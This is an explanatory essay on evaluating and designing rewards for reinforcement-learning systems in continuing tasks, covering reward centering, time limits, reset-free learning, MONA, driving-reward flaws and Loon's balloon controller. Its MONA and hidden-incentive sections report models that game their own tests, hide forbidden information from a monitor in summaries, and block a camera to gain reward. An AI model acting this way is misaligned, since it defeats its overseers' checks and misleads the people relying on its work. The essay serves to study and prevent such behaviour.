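The average reward can rank policies, but it does little to help a system choose its next action, because one action among millions barely changes the average. Average-reward methods therefore also estimate a differential value for each state, which is the expected total of future rewards after subtracting the average from each one.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states, here called X, Y and Z. The system cycles through them in that order, earning 3 when it moves from X to Y and nothing on the other two moves, so its average reward is 1. Starting from X, the rewards minus the average are 2, −1 and −1, repeating. Their running total is 2, 1, 0, repeating, which averages 1. This average is the differential value of X. The same calculation gives −1 for Y and 0 for Z. X has the highest value because the reward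 comes immediately after it.

A discounted value contains the same information, along with a large constant:

discounted value = r̄ / (1 − γ) + differential value + a small error

The error disappears as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values of X, Y and Z are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Each value includes a constant, 100, which is the same for all three states and so doesn't help the system choose an action. At γ = 0.999 the constant is 1,000, so a neural network has to learn values near 1,000 accurately enough to detect differences of 1 or 2.

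Reward centering removes most of this constant. The system keeps a running estimate of its average reward and subtracts it from each reward before learning from it. If the system is learning about one policy while following another, a simple running average estimates the wrong quantity, so Naik and colleagues use a corrected version. They tested the method on a simulated queue, in which the system accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. At γ = 0.999, the standard algorithm learned values of around 1,434, compared with about 0.5 with centering. The standard algorithm also performed worse as γ approached 1, while the centered version did not. Wan and colleagues later found that centering helped on larger tasks too, but that developers still had to choose γ carefully.

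In theory, subtracting a constant from every reward in a continuing task is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. Adding c to every reward raises each policy's average reward by c and its discounted return by c / (1 − γ), so the ranking stays the same. In an episodic task, the constant can change the ranking because policies can differ in how many steps they take. Naik and colleagues describe a system that crosses a grid to reach a goal and loses 1 point per step, so the shortest route is best. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, all routes score zero. If the designer adds 2, the system earns a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

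The constant also affects how people read a score. Policy B's average of 2 is twice policy A's average of 1. After a designer adds 5 to every reward, the averages are 7 and 6, and B's is only 17 percent higher, although neither policy has changed. Calling one policy "twice as good" makes sense only if a score of zero has a real meaning, such as no parcels sorted.

### Losses that the average ignores

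Average reward also has a serious weakness. Grand-Clément and Petrik write that it "ignores any return gathered in finite time". Suppose a robot starts a fire on its first day, which loses it a million points, and then earns 1 point per step forever. After T steps, the fire has lowered its average by 1,000,000 / T. At ten steps a second, that is about 0.04 after a month and 0.003 after a year. In the limit the effect is zero, so this robot has the same long-run average as one that never starts a fire.

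Repeated losses do lower the average. If the robot starts a fire every ten million steps, or about every 12 days, its average is permanently 0.1 lower.

Discounting has the opposite problem. A fire in the first second counts almost in full, but with γ = 0.99, a fire ten minutes later counts so little that a million-point loss lowers the starting score by less than 10⁻²⁰ of a point.

Differential values help to some extent. Dewanto and colleagues show that a policy's expected total after many steps is approximately its average reward times the number of steps, T, plus the differential value of its starting state. The total is 2T − 20 for policy B and T − 1,000,000 for the robot that started the fire. When two policies have the same average, an evaluator can choose the one with the higher differential value and so reject the robot that started the fire. Blackwell optimality includes this tie-break.

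It only breaks ties, however. If the robot that started the fire earned 1.001 points per step instead of 1, it would win on average reward, even though it would need a billion steps, or more than three years, to make up the loss. The company might well scrap it before then. An operator concerned about fires should count them separately, or at least compare total rewards over a stated period, such as the robot's expected service life.

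### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The robot in that example went back to work after the fire, but some failures are permanent. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until it breaks beyond repair, and nothing afterward. If it has the same small chance of breaking at every step, it will eventually break, so its long-run average is zero. A robot that typically lasts ten minutes and one that typically lasts ten years get the same score. Dewanto and Gallagher note that this happens in any task that inevitably ends in a state with no further reward. The evaluator can instead compare robots by the total points each is expected to earn before it breaks. If the company would replace the robot, the evaluator can also treat the replacement as part of the operation, including its cost and the lost time.

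Running a single machine for longer may not help when failures are permanent. Suppose one machine in ten develops a permanent fault during installation and earns nothing, while the others earn 1 point per step. The expected average is 0.9 points per step, but a year-long test of one machine would give either 0 or 1, so the evaluator would learn more from short tests of many machines.

Permanent failures also break the mathematical guarantees for systems that learn while they work. These guarantees usually limit the system's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the start. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) presents an algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Quadrupling the running time roughly halves the limit on regret per step, so the system's average reward approaches the best possible.

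Their proof requires the task to be "weakly communicating", which means that the system must be able to get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. A robot that can fall over but can't stand up again violates this condition.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why some such condition is necessary. The system has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. After a wrong guess, the system loses the same amount of reward at every later step, so its regret per step never falls. For the same reason, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) assumes that the best achievable average reward is the same from every state.

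Even a mistake that can be undone can cause trouble. Bartlett and Tewari also prove that for any algorithm, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the time needed to get back to the best state. If recovery takes weeks, the system may have to run for years before the guarantee is useful.

Theorists often avoid the difficulty by assuming that the system is reset periodically or can recover from every error. Others compare the system's performance only with the best it could still have done from the states it reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that a system that has entered Hell counts as successful by that standard, because nothing it does there makes any difference. They object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward.

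Plaut and colleagues instead let the system ask a mentor for help when it meets an unfamiliar situation. The mentor demonstrates what to do before the system acts, so the system doesn't have to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. They prove that the system's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become increasingly rare. Their main assumption is that what the system learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

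This is an advance because the proof allows for permanent failures and needs no resets. But the guarantee is weak when situations can differ in many ways. If describing a situation requires ten numbers, halving the limit on regret per step takes about four million times as many steps. The guarantee also compares the system with its mentor instead of the best possible policy, so a system that learns from a careless operator could satisfy it while being careless.

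## Dividing an endless task into episodes, and learning without resets

Developers can avoid some of the difficulties of endless tasks by dividing the work into episodes. They might train a parcel robot in runs of 1,000 steps, or score each shift separately. Short runs are easy to compare, and starting each one from a different state gives the system more varied experience. But each episode has an ending that the real task doesn't have, and the system can learn to act as if that ending were real.

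### Terminal states and time limits

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways a run can end. A run terminates when the system reaches a terminal state, and is truncated when time runs out, regardless of the system's state.

Many learning algorithms need to know which one happened. After each step, they adjust their estimate of a state's value toward a target:

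target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step in a task that never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so every state is worth 100. The learning target for each step is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, or 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the next state is terminal, no rewards follow it and the target is 1. Software that reports a time limit as a terminal state therefore gives the algorithm a target of 1 for a state that is worth 100.

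*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a common mistake. The wrong targets get mixed in with the right ones. If runs last 300 steps and the robot can't tell how much time is left, about one target in 300 is wrong, and the estimate settles near 75 instead of 100. With runs of 50 steps, it settles near 34. The effect is the same as lowering γ to 0.987 for the 300-step runs and 0.970 for the 50-step runs.

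An error of the same size in every state might do little harm. But if the robot reached the far end of an aisle only in the last minute of each run, the wrong targets would be concentrated there, and the robot could learn to avoid a place where it would have worked well.

The remedy is to keep the estimated value of the next state in the learning target whenever a time limit, rather than the task itself, ends the run. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training in runs of 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another test, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the corrected version reached far more targets than the standard one. *Learning to Locomote*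 (2020) also found clear gains on two simulated walking robots, and noted that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits.

But the wrong target can sometimes help. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated cheetah with 1,000 to 200,000 steps between resets. It learned much worse with the longer gaps, even though it was running on an endless plain and didn't need resets. The researchers attributed this to the long chain of estimates, each of which depends on the next. When they treated every 1,000th step as an ending, without moving the cheetah, it learned well again. In the example above, one false ending in 1,000 steps would lower the estimated value only from 100 to 91, which seems a small error to accept for stable training.

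The same trick failed for a simulated fish that had to swim to a goal. Once the fish arrived, it had to leave before it could practice reaching the goal again, and a false ending didn't make it leave.

### Behavior near a deadline

When a task has a real deadline, the system's input should include the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state problem. The system can wait in a safe state for no reward, or jump to a second state and earn 1 point. It can't leave the second state, and it loses 1 point at every later step. If the run ends after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait and jump at the last step. Without the time remaining as input, the system can't learn this plan, and the best it can do is stay in the safe state.

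Adding the time left to the system's observations solves the problem, but it also produces behavior that makes sense only if nothing comes afterward. With runs of 300 steps and a visible clock, Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining a little distance and falling over. This works well at the end of a race, but a robot that had to keep working would need someone to pick it up.

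Deadlines can also encourage risk. In another of the group's examples, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue gives it a 50 percent chance of moving up one place. Overtaking gives it an 80 percent chance, but also a 10 percent chance of a collision that ends the run. If the car is one place from the exit, overtaking is better with one step left, but with 20 steps left the car is almost certain to get there by waiting. A taxi company that scored its cars on trips completed before midnight could reward the same kind of overtaking in the last few minutes.

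A parcel robot scored on each shift separately could raise its score by skipping charging. Suppose it sorts 1,000 parcels an hour in an eight-hour shift and needs 20 minutes of that shift to charge for the next one. If it keeps sorting instead, it handles 333 more parcels. The next shift then starts with a flat battery and loses an hour, or 1,000 parcels. The first shift looks about 4 percent better, but the total over both shifts is 667 parcels lower. The robot could put off cleaning a gripper or changing a filter in the same way.

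The operator could correct the score by adding an estimate of what the battery charge, the state of the gripper and the backlog are worth to the next shift. Partial-episode bootstrapping makes the same kind of correction during training. Lengthening the period also works, because 333 parcels are about 0.004 percent of a year's sorting at that rate, but a yearly score arrives too late to help anyone choose between two controllers this month.

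### Short periods as a safeguard

A short scored period can also be useful because, if a system gains nothing from later rewards, its training gives it no reason to manipulate what happens later.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news recommender whose owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its accuracy by learning to predict better or by making its audience more predictable, for instance by driving away users whose tastes are hard to guess. If it learns only from the current click, its training does not reward it for changing the audience. They call the incentive "hidden" in this case because it exists but the system does not act on it.

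They then tested whether the incentive stays hidden, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated on the previous step | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected on the previous step | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next step. A system that optimizes only for immediate reward should therefore defect every time. Cooperation is the warning sign in this test, because it means the system is giving up reward now to increase its future reward.

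With γ set to zero, a standard algorithm almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many copies and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, even though each copy still learned only from immediate rewards. On the step used to compare copies, one that had been cooperating scored 0 and one that had been defecting scored −0.5, so the outer loop kept the cooperators.

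Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, another common algorithm, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs with the discount factor γ set to zero. It usually repeats its last action, so it mostly cooperates right after having cooperated, when rewards are higher, and it can wrongly attribute those higher rewards to cooperating now. Setting γ to zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior.

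Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the systems through several copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own earlier actions. In the simple tests, it reduced cooperation almost to the original level, but with ten systems and very frequent comparisons, the systems still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. There, the outer loop made the recommenders more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumes that reading about a topic increases interest in it, so it can't show how large the effect would be among real readers.

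A company can create an outer loop without intending to. If it runs 20 versions of a controller and copies the settings of the best one each month, it selects for anything that raises the monthly score, including effects on customers or equipment that no version could have learned to seek from its own rewards. To find a system's real scoring period, an evaluator has to look at how people choose between versions as well as at the discount factor.

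### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Complete short-sightedness would make most systems useless, since a robot that optimizes only for the next second never goes to its charger. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to keep the safeguard while still producing useful long-term behavior. Training scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later, and ignores the rewards that actually follow. The parcel robot would earn no immediate reward for plugging itself in, but an overseer who knows about the next shift would give it credit.

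MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Later reward never counts toward an earlier step, so the system has no incentive to set up such a hack, and the overseer doesn't need to spot it.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and more reward when its code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to make the tests trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate,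 high-quality tests.

In a second experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then used its own summaries to decide on them. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass forbidden information through the summaries by changing their tone, which a monitor didn't catch. With MONA it did not learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as the permitted information allowed.

The last experiment used a small grid with two boxes, where the system was meant to push one into a hole. It earned 1 point per box, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The system could earn 2 points by first blocking the camera's view with a box, then getting both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original experiment's released data. Ordinary training led to the camera trick in 91.5 percent of cases and to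 the intended behavior in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the number of future steps that counted in the grid task. The system blocked the camera more often with longer horizons. With very short horizons, it sometimes failed to do the task at all, particularly when the researchers added random errors to the overseer's judgments. It usually behaved as intended over some range in between. A designer of a real system wouldn't know where that range lies, because finding it requires knowing how many steps the worst trick takes.

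With a short period, the system can't discover good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. In theory, if the overseer judges each action by how well an expert would do from there, the system will do at least as well as the expert, and with perfect judgments it will find the best policy. So performance depends heavily on the overseer, and the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. In Go, where the final result is exactly what the designers want, the method would weaken play without any benefit.

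MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. MONA requires the overseer to judge actions without seeing how they turn out. When the researchers instead based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from them, the hidden signals came back.

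Partial-episode bootstrapping and MONA both add a term for the future at the point where the period stops, and they differ mainly in where that term comes from. With bootstrapping, the system learns it from later results, so it can find plans that nobody anticipated, including harmful ones. With MONA, a person or another model supplies it in advance. Bootstrapping is the natural choice where the reward is reliable, as it may be for a simple mechanical task, and MONA is more attractive where the reward is easy to cheat.

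Good overseers may be hard to build. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the system did not block the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This was a small pilot, mostly with one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. A system that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat, so the absence of camera-blocking isn't yet evidence of safety.

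### Simulated robots without resets

Most of these experiments still returned the system to a starting state after each run. Wan and colleagues removed the resets to test how much the algorithms depend on them. They used five simulated tasks: a swimmer and a four-legged "ant" had to move forward, a humanoid had to stand up, one robot arm had to reach a target, and another had to push an object to a target. The simulation repositioned the targets and objects from time to time, but not the robots. The researchers chose or modified the tasks so that a robot could always recover in principle, for example by giving the ant's legs enough range of motion to turn it back over.

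They tested four widely used algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO), with ten runs of 3 million steps for each algorithm on each task. Each algorithm failed to learn to swim, stand up or walk reasonably well in most of its runs. The researchers then repeated the training with random resets, which occurred on average once every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage by which the best of these three rates increased each algorithm's lead over random actions.

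| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| Humanoid standing up | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Ant | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
| Arm reaching a target | n/a | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Arm pushing an object | 2 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

DDPG did worse than random actions on the reaching task without resets, so a percentage gain would be meaningless. For SAC on the swimmer, a gain of 1,384 percent means its lead over random actions became almost 15 times as large. The figure is so high partly because SAC had learned so little without resets. Choosing the best of three rates also somewhat overstates the benefit of resets. Still, the gains on the three harder tasks are too large to be explained by that choice, while the arms hardly benefited.

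Wan and colleagues found two causes. In the standing task, the humanoid stayed in nearly the same low position for long periods under DDPG. It could have escaped, but DDPG didn't explore enough to learn how, and a random reset moved the humanoid out of that position instead.

The swimmer had a different problem, caused by how the simulation recorded the angle of its front segment. The angle never wrapped around, so the same position had a different value after each full turn. With TD3, the angle drifted to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, in the first million steps. The algorithm kept receiving new values for positions the swimmer had already been in. The researchers converted every angle to its equivalent between −π and π and trained again without resets. The gains were 1,608 percent for DDPG, 347 percent for TD3 and 1,027 percent for SAC.

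Much of the apparent need for resets on this task came from how the designers had represented an angle. Real machines also have many numbers that only grow, such as total running hours or parcels handled since installation. Engineers should probably check for these before paying someone to reset a robot.

The walking robots discussed earlier under endless games had automatic resets, but each fall just lost them points within one endless task. Huang's *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* shows that treating episodes as part of one endless task is mathematically sound, because a training process that keeps starting new episodes is an endless loop with a steady state, provided the episodes have a finite average length.

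With SAC, a humanoid robot trained on the endless version of the task fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps and earned 8.0 points per step. One trained on separate episodes fell about once and earned 6.2 points per step. The first robot scored higher, but it fell too often to be useful in a warehouse.

The size of the penalty for falling therefore matters a great deal. Raising it from 1 point to 100 reduced the falls of SAC's humanoid from 215 to 2, while its reward before penalties stayed at 7.6. TD3's humanoid also fell far less and earned more reward. The higher penalty did not help everywhere, and PPO's humanoid lost reward. But these results suggest that designers should try training with a larger penalty before assuming that a safer robot has to be slower.

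Finally, Wan and colleagues let the system decide when to reset, much as a cleaning robot caught in cables might ask someone to carry it back to its dock. In theory this is better than a fixed rule, because the system can avoid unnecessary resets, but the results were mixed. PPO did better on two of five tasks, while all four algorithms did considerably worse with the humanoid, which now had to learn when it could not recover from a fall. Some systems were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might narrow the gap.

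### Robots that undo their own work

On a physical robot, a reset usually means that a person puts things back. A robot learning to close a door needs someone to open it again, perhaps thousands of times. Reset-free learning tries to avoid this. In its simplest form, the robot learns one policy that closes the door and another that opens it, and alternates between them. Each policy leaves the door in the other's starting position, so the robot can practice overnight without help. The method fails if the robot does something it can't undo, such as pushing an object out of reach.

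Sharma and colleagues built a set of six simulated tasks, called EARL, to compare such methods. Standard training typically resets a robot every 100 to 1,000 steps, while EARL resets it every 100,000 to 400,000. EARL's deployment score measures how well the final policy does the task from a normal starting state, and its continuing score is the average reward the robot collects throughout training. For a cleaning robot, the first would measure how well it can clean a messy home, and the second how clean it keeps the home while it learns.

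The table gives deployment scores for three of the tasks, averaged over five runs, where 1 is perfect.

| Training method | Placing a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second policy undoes the first | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Second policy seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum of practice tasks | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
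| Ordinary learning, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reset-free methods did very well on the mug and door tasks, but all of them failed on the peg task. The researchers suspect that frequent resets help by keeping the robot near the start and the goal, where practice is useful. Without resets, the gripper drifted into corners and the peg got stuck around its box.

The wandering did make the policies less sensitive to where the robot started. When the researchers started the mug task from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37 percent of its performance, the one from the two-way method lost 14 percent, and the one from the curriculum lost 2 percent. A robot that has never practiced outside its usual starting positions may do better in the standard test than on the job.

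The two scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. Ordinary learning with rare resets never closed the door in the deployment test, yet it collected an average of 0.37 points per step during training. The two-way method closed the door every time in the test but collected only 0.33 during training, because it kept opening the door to practice and an open door earns nothing. Ordinary learning can collect reward by leaving the door shut. The deployment score suits a factory that pays for a month of training before the real work starts. If the robot has to learn on the job, its evaluation should include the reward it loses while practicing.

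Reset-free methods have improved since then. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) introduced RISC, which had the best overall results of any reset-free method on EARL. It matched or beat training with frequent resets on both the door and peg tasks. Every earlier reset-free method in the table had failed on the peg task. These tasks are still simulations, where nothing wears out and the peg never rolls out of reach.

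### Worlds that outgrow a fixed policy

All of these tests assume that a system can eventually finish learning. Researchers in continual learning doubt that this is true of many real tasks. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any system in it, so a system that keeps adapting will do better than one that settles on a fixed policy.

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgarCL, a test for such systems based on the online game Agar.io. The player controls a round cell that grows by absorbing food and smaller cells while avoiding larger ones. Its reward is its change in mass. The game never ends. When the player dies, it returns as a small cell, but the world doesn't reset, so the opponent that ate it keeps the extra mass.

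The task also changes as the player succeeds. A cell slows down as it gains mass, and one 100 times as heavy moves at less than a seventh of the speed. The view zooms out to keep the whole cell visible, and the best tactics change because small opponents can outrun it. Most earlier tests of continual learning switched abruptly between tasks on a schedule. In AgarCL, much of the change is gradual and results from the player's own actions, which is closer to a delivery service getting more customers because it works well.

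Mohamed and colleagues tried three standard algorithms and three methods designed for continual learning, and none of them played the full game well. They also took policies from their best system after 32 million and 48 million training steps, stopped them from learning, and let them play. The policies' performance collapsed over time in the harder settings but not in the easier ones.

That result shows a problem with the usual way of evaluating a system, which is to freeze it, test it for a while and report its average performance. A short test could have ended before the collapse began. The other players in AgarCL follow fixed, hand-written rules, so even this world is more predictable than a street or a warehouse. An evaluator of a frozen policy should at least plot its performance over time and run the test long enough for the policy's effects on its surroundings to appear.

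## Writing a reward for a machine at work

AgarCL's reward, the change in a cell's mass, follows from the aim of the game. No rulebook defines good work for a taxi or a cooling plant, so a designer has to choose quantities that sensors can measure, give each a weight and add them up. The designer hopes that the total will rank different ways of working as people would.

Designers often set the weights by hand. *Trajectory tracking control of parafoil systems via soft actor-critic*, on steering a gliding parachute along a planned path, gives heading a weight of 0.5, distance from the path 0.4 and smooth control 0.1. To discourage the system from ending runs early, the designers multiplied each reward by the fraction of the maximum time that the run lasted. If every step scored the same, a run of half the maximum length would earn a quarter of the full total.

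### The price of a crash

Suppose a driverless car earns 1 point per kilometer and loses 100 points per crash. If it crashes once every k kilometers, its average reward is 1 − 100/k points per kilometer. A parked car earns nothing, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometers. A car that crashed every 200 kilometers, about once a week for someone who commutes 20 kilometers each way, would still average half a point per kilometer.

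The same weight determines how much extra risk a faster trip can justify. A car that averages 60 kilometers an hour and crashes every 1,000 kilometers earns 54 points an hour, while one that averages 50 kilometers an hour and crashes every 10,000 kilometers earns 49.5. The faster car scores higher despite crashing ten times as often per kilometer. Any penalty above about 182 points would reverse the order, but the right penalty can't be determined from the arithmetic.

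### Crash rates that published rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. They estimated the total reward for three cases: a car that reaches its destination, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Most people would rank the successful trip first and the crash last. Nine of the ten publications gave enough information for the comparison, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher than staying parked.

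One of the seven faulty rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and consisted mainly of 1 point per meter of progress. A car that crashed after 500 meters scored about 501 points, because the worst possible collision damage deducted only 0.00002 points and leaving the lane deducted 2. A parked car scored zero. Another reward penalized the car for every moment below its target speed, so staying parked until time ran out scored −3,711, while crashing halfway scored 175. A successful trip still scored highest in all nine cases, since a crash forfeits the rest of the trip. But the seven faulty rewards would give a system that drives badly no incentive to stay off the road.

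For the two rewards with the right order, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes each would accept. One was for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a crash and gained 1 for getting across. A four-second crossing therefore earned 0.8, a crash halfway earned −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second time limit earned −1. If a share p of attempts succeed, trying to cross scores the same as waiting when

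0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is p = 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing covers about 20 meters, so this reward favors driving even if the car crashes every 0.11 kilometers. For the other reward, which is for driving among pedestrians, the threshold is one crash every 1.02 kilometers. By the researchers' estimate, drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

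These totals depend on assumptions about speed and route length, and one of the seven faulty rewards was for a racing game. But no reasonable change in the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

The penalties are low for a practical reason. If crashes are penalized too heavily, a beginner may learn that it is safest never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. That seems right, because a penalty chosen to help a beginner learn isn't necessarily a good measure of a finished system.

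### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues turned their review into eight checks that a designer can apply before training or soon after. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the others warns of a possible fault.

| What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 publications did this, for example by penalizing lane changes |
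| Trips in a different order from people's | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | The other two accepted a crash every 1.02 km or less |
| Loopholes that a trained system exploits | A car drives in circles to collect the reward for progress again and again |
| Missing outcomes | A reward for progress alone ignores harsh braking |
| Outcomes that count twice | A crash penalty and a charge for repairs both cover damage to the car |
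| Tuning the reward until training goes well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| An incomplete description | Only 1 of 10 publications gave the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length |

Rewarding a car for how it drives is a form of reward shaping, and it can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. None of the eight closely examined publications that used such rewards separated them from the real objective, so none could claim the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved for safe additions to a reward.

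A designer who adjusts the weights by trial and error until one algorithm drives well on one simulated road has fitted the reward to that algorithm and that road. The reward's effect elsewhere is unknown, and any comparison with another algorithm is unfair. Knox and colleagues do accept changes to the reward when watching the system teaches the designer something about what people want.

The checks can rule out bad rewards, but passing them doesn't make a reward good. Progress, for instance, is hard to measure. If it is the fraction of the route the car has covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the cancellations. Obeying the law is even harder to measure, because fines, hours in court and time in prison come in different units.

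Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure agencies use to weigh small changes in the risk of death. If a kilometer of driving were worth $1 after running costs, and deaths were the only harm, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million kilometers. An explicit price is easier to dispute than a weight of 0.4. But the price does not show whose interests should count, since the passenger benefits and a pedestrian may bear the risk.

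### Balloons that stay near a ground station

Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons could not propel themselves sideways, so they changed altitude to reach a wind that blew the right way, pumping air in to sink and releasing it to rise. To provide a reliable signal, a balloon had to stay within 50 kilometers of a ground station, and it might be in the air for hundreds of days.

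Marc Bellemare and colleagues at Google and Loon published a learned controller for this task in 2020. Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, reproduce its reward. The balloon earns 1 point per step within 50 kilometers of the station. Outside that circle, at a distance of d kilometers, it earns

reward = 0.4 × 2^(−(d − 50)/100)

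According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, the reward is 0.4 just outside the circle and halves with every further 100 kilometers, reaching 0.2 at 150 kilometers. The sudden drop at the edge makes being inside clearly better, and the gradual decline beyond it gives a balloon that has drifted away some reward for coming back.

A separate safety layer guarded against the main ways to lose a balloon. The documentation for the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google later released, lists these as running out of power, flying too low, and having too much or too little gas pressure. In the simulator, the safety layer can still fail in extreme conditions.

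Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes how Loon trained the controller on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight and then tested it on real balloons. In July 2019, a balloon with a learned controller flew over Peru near one that used StationSeeker, which engineers had tuned by hand for years. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, but with only one balloon per controller, luck could explain the difference.

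The next test was more convincing. Over 39 days, a newer version of the learned controller flew a group of balloons above the Pacific for nearly 3,000 hours in total, equivalent to about three balloons in the air at all times. Loon had chosen a location where StationSeeker already performed very well. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that the learned controller stayed on target 7 percent more often and drew about 4 watts less power. Loon then put it into normal operation. (The company closed in 2021. Time near a ground station doesn't measure whether a balloon service can pay for itself.)

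StationSeeker may not have been the strongest controller to compare against. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025), Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues object that researchers usually compare learned balloon controllers only with simple hand-written rules. They built a planner that simulates possible changes in altitude, improves the most promising plan, carries out the first part and plans again. In Google's simulator, with the same wind information, the planner kept the balloon in range up to 24 percent longer than Loon's learned controller. That is a gain of 1.8 hours a day, which implies about 9.3 hours in range instead of 7.5.

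The planner needs more computing during the flight, and this comparison was done only in simulation. Still, the balloon work is better evidence that people can write a usable reward for the task than that reinforcement learning is the best way to pursue it.

The reward was also the same everywhere inside the circle, so a balloon earned nothing extra for moving to the center. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) shows an example where this helped. StationSeeker headed for the center and the wind pushed it out, while the learned controller stayed in range longer by keeping to the edge.

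Saunders and colleagues found the same habit harmful in simulations of cheaper latex balloons. They trained one controller with the original reward and another with a reward that fell from 1 at the center of the circle to about 0.7 at the edge. By the end of training, both averaged about 45 steps inside the circle. On a month of winds that neither had encountered, the controller trained with the original reward averaged 14 steps inside the circle and reached it in 29 percent of flights. The one trained with the modified reward averaged 23 steps and reached it in 49 percent.

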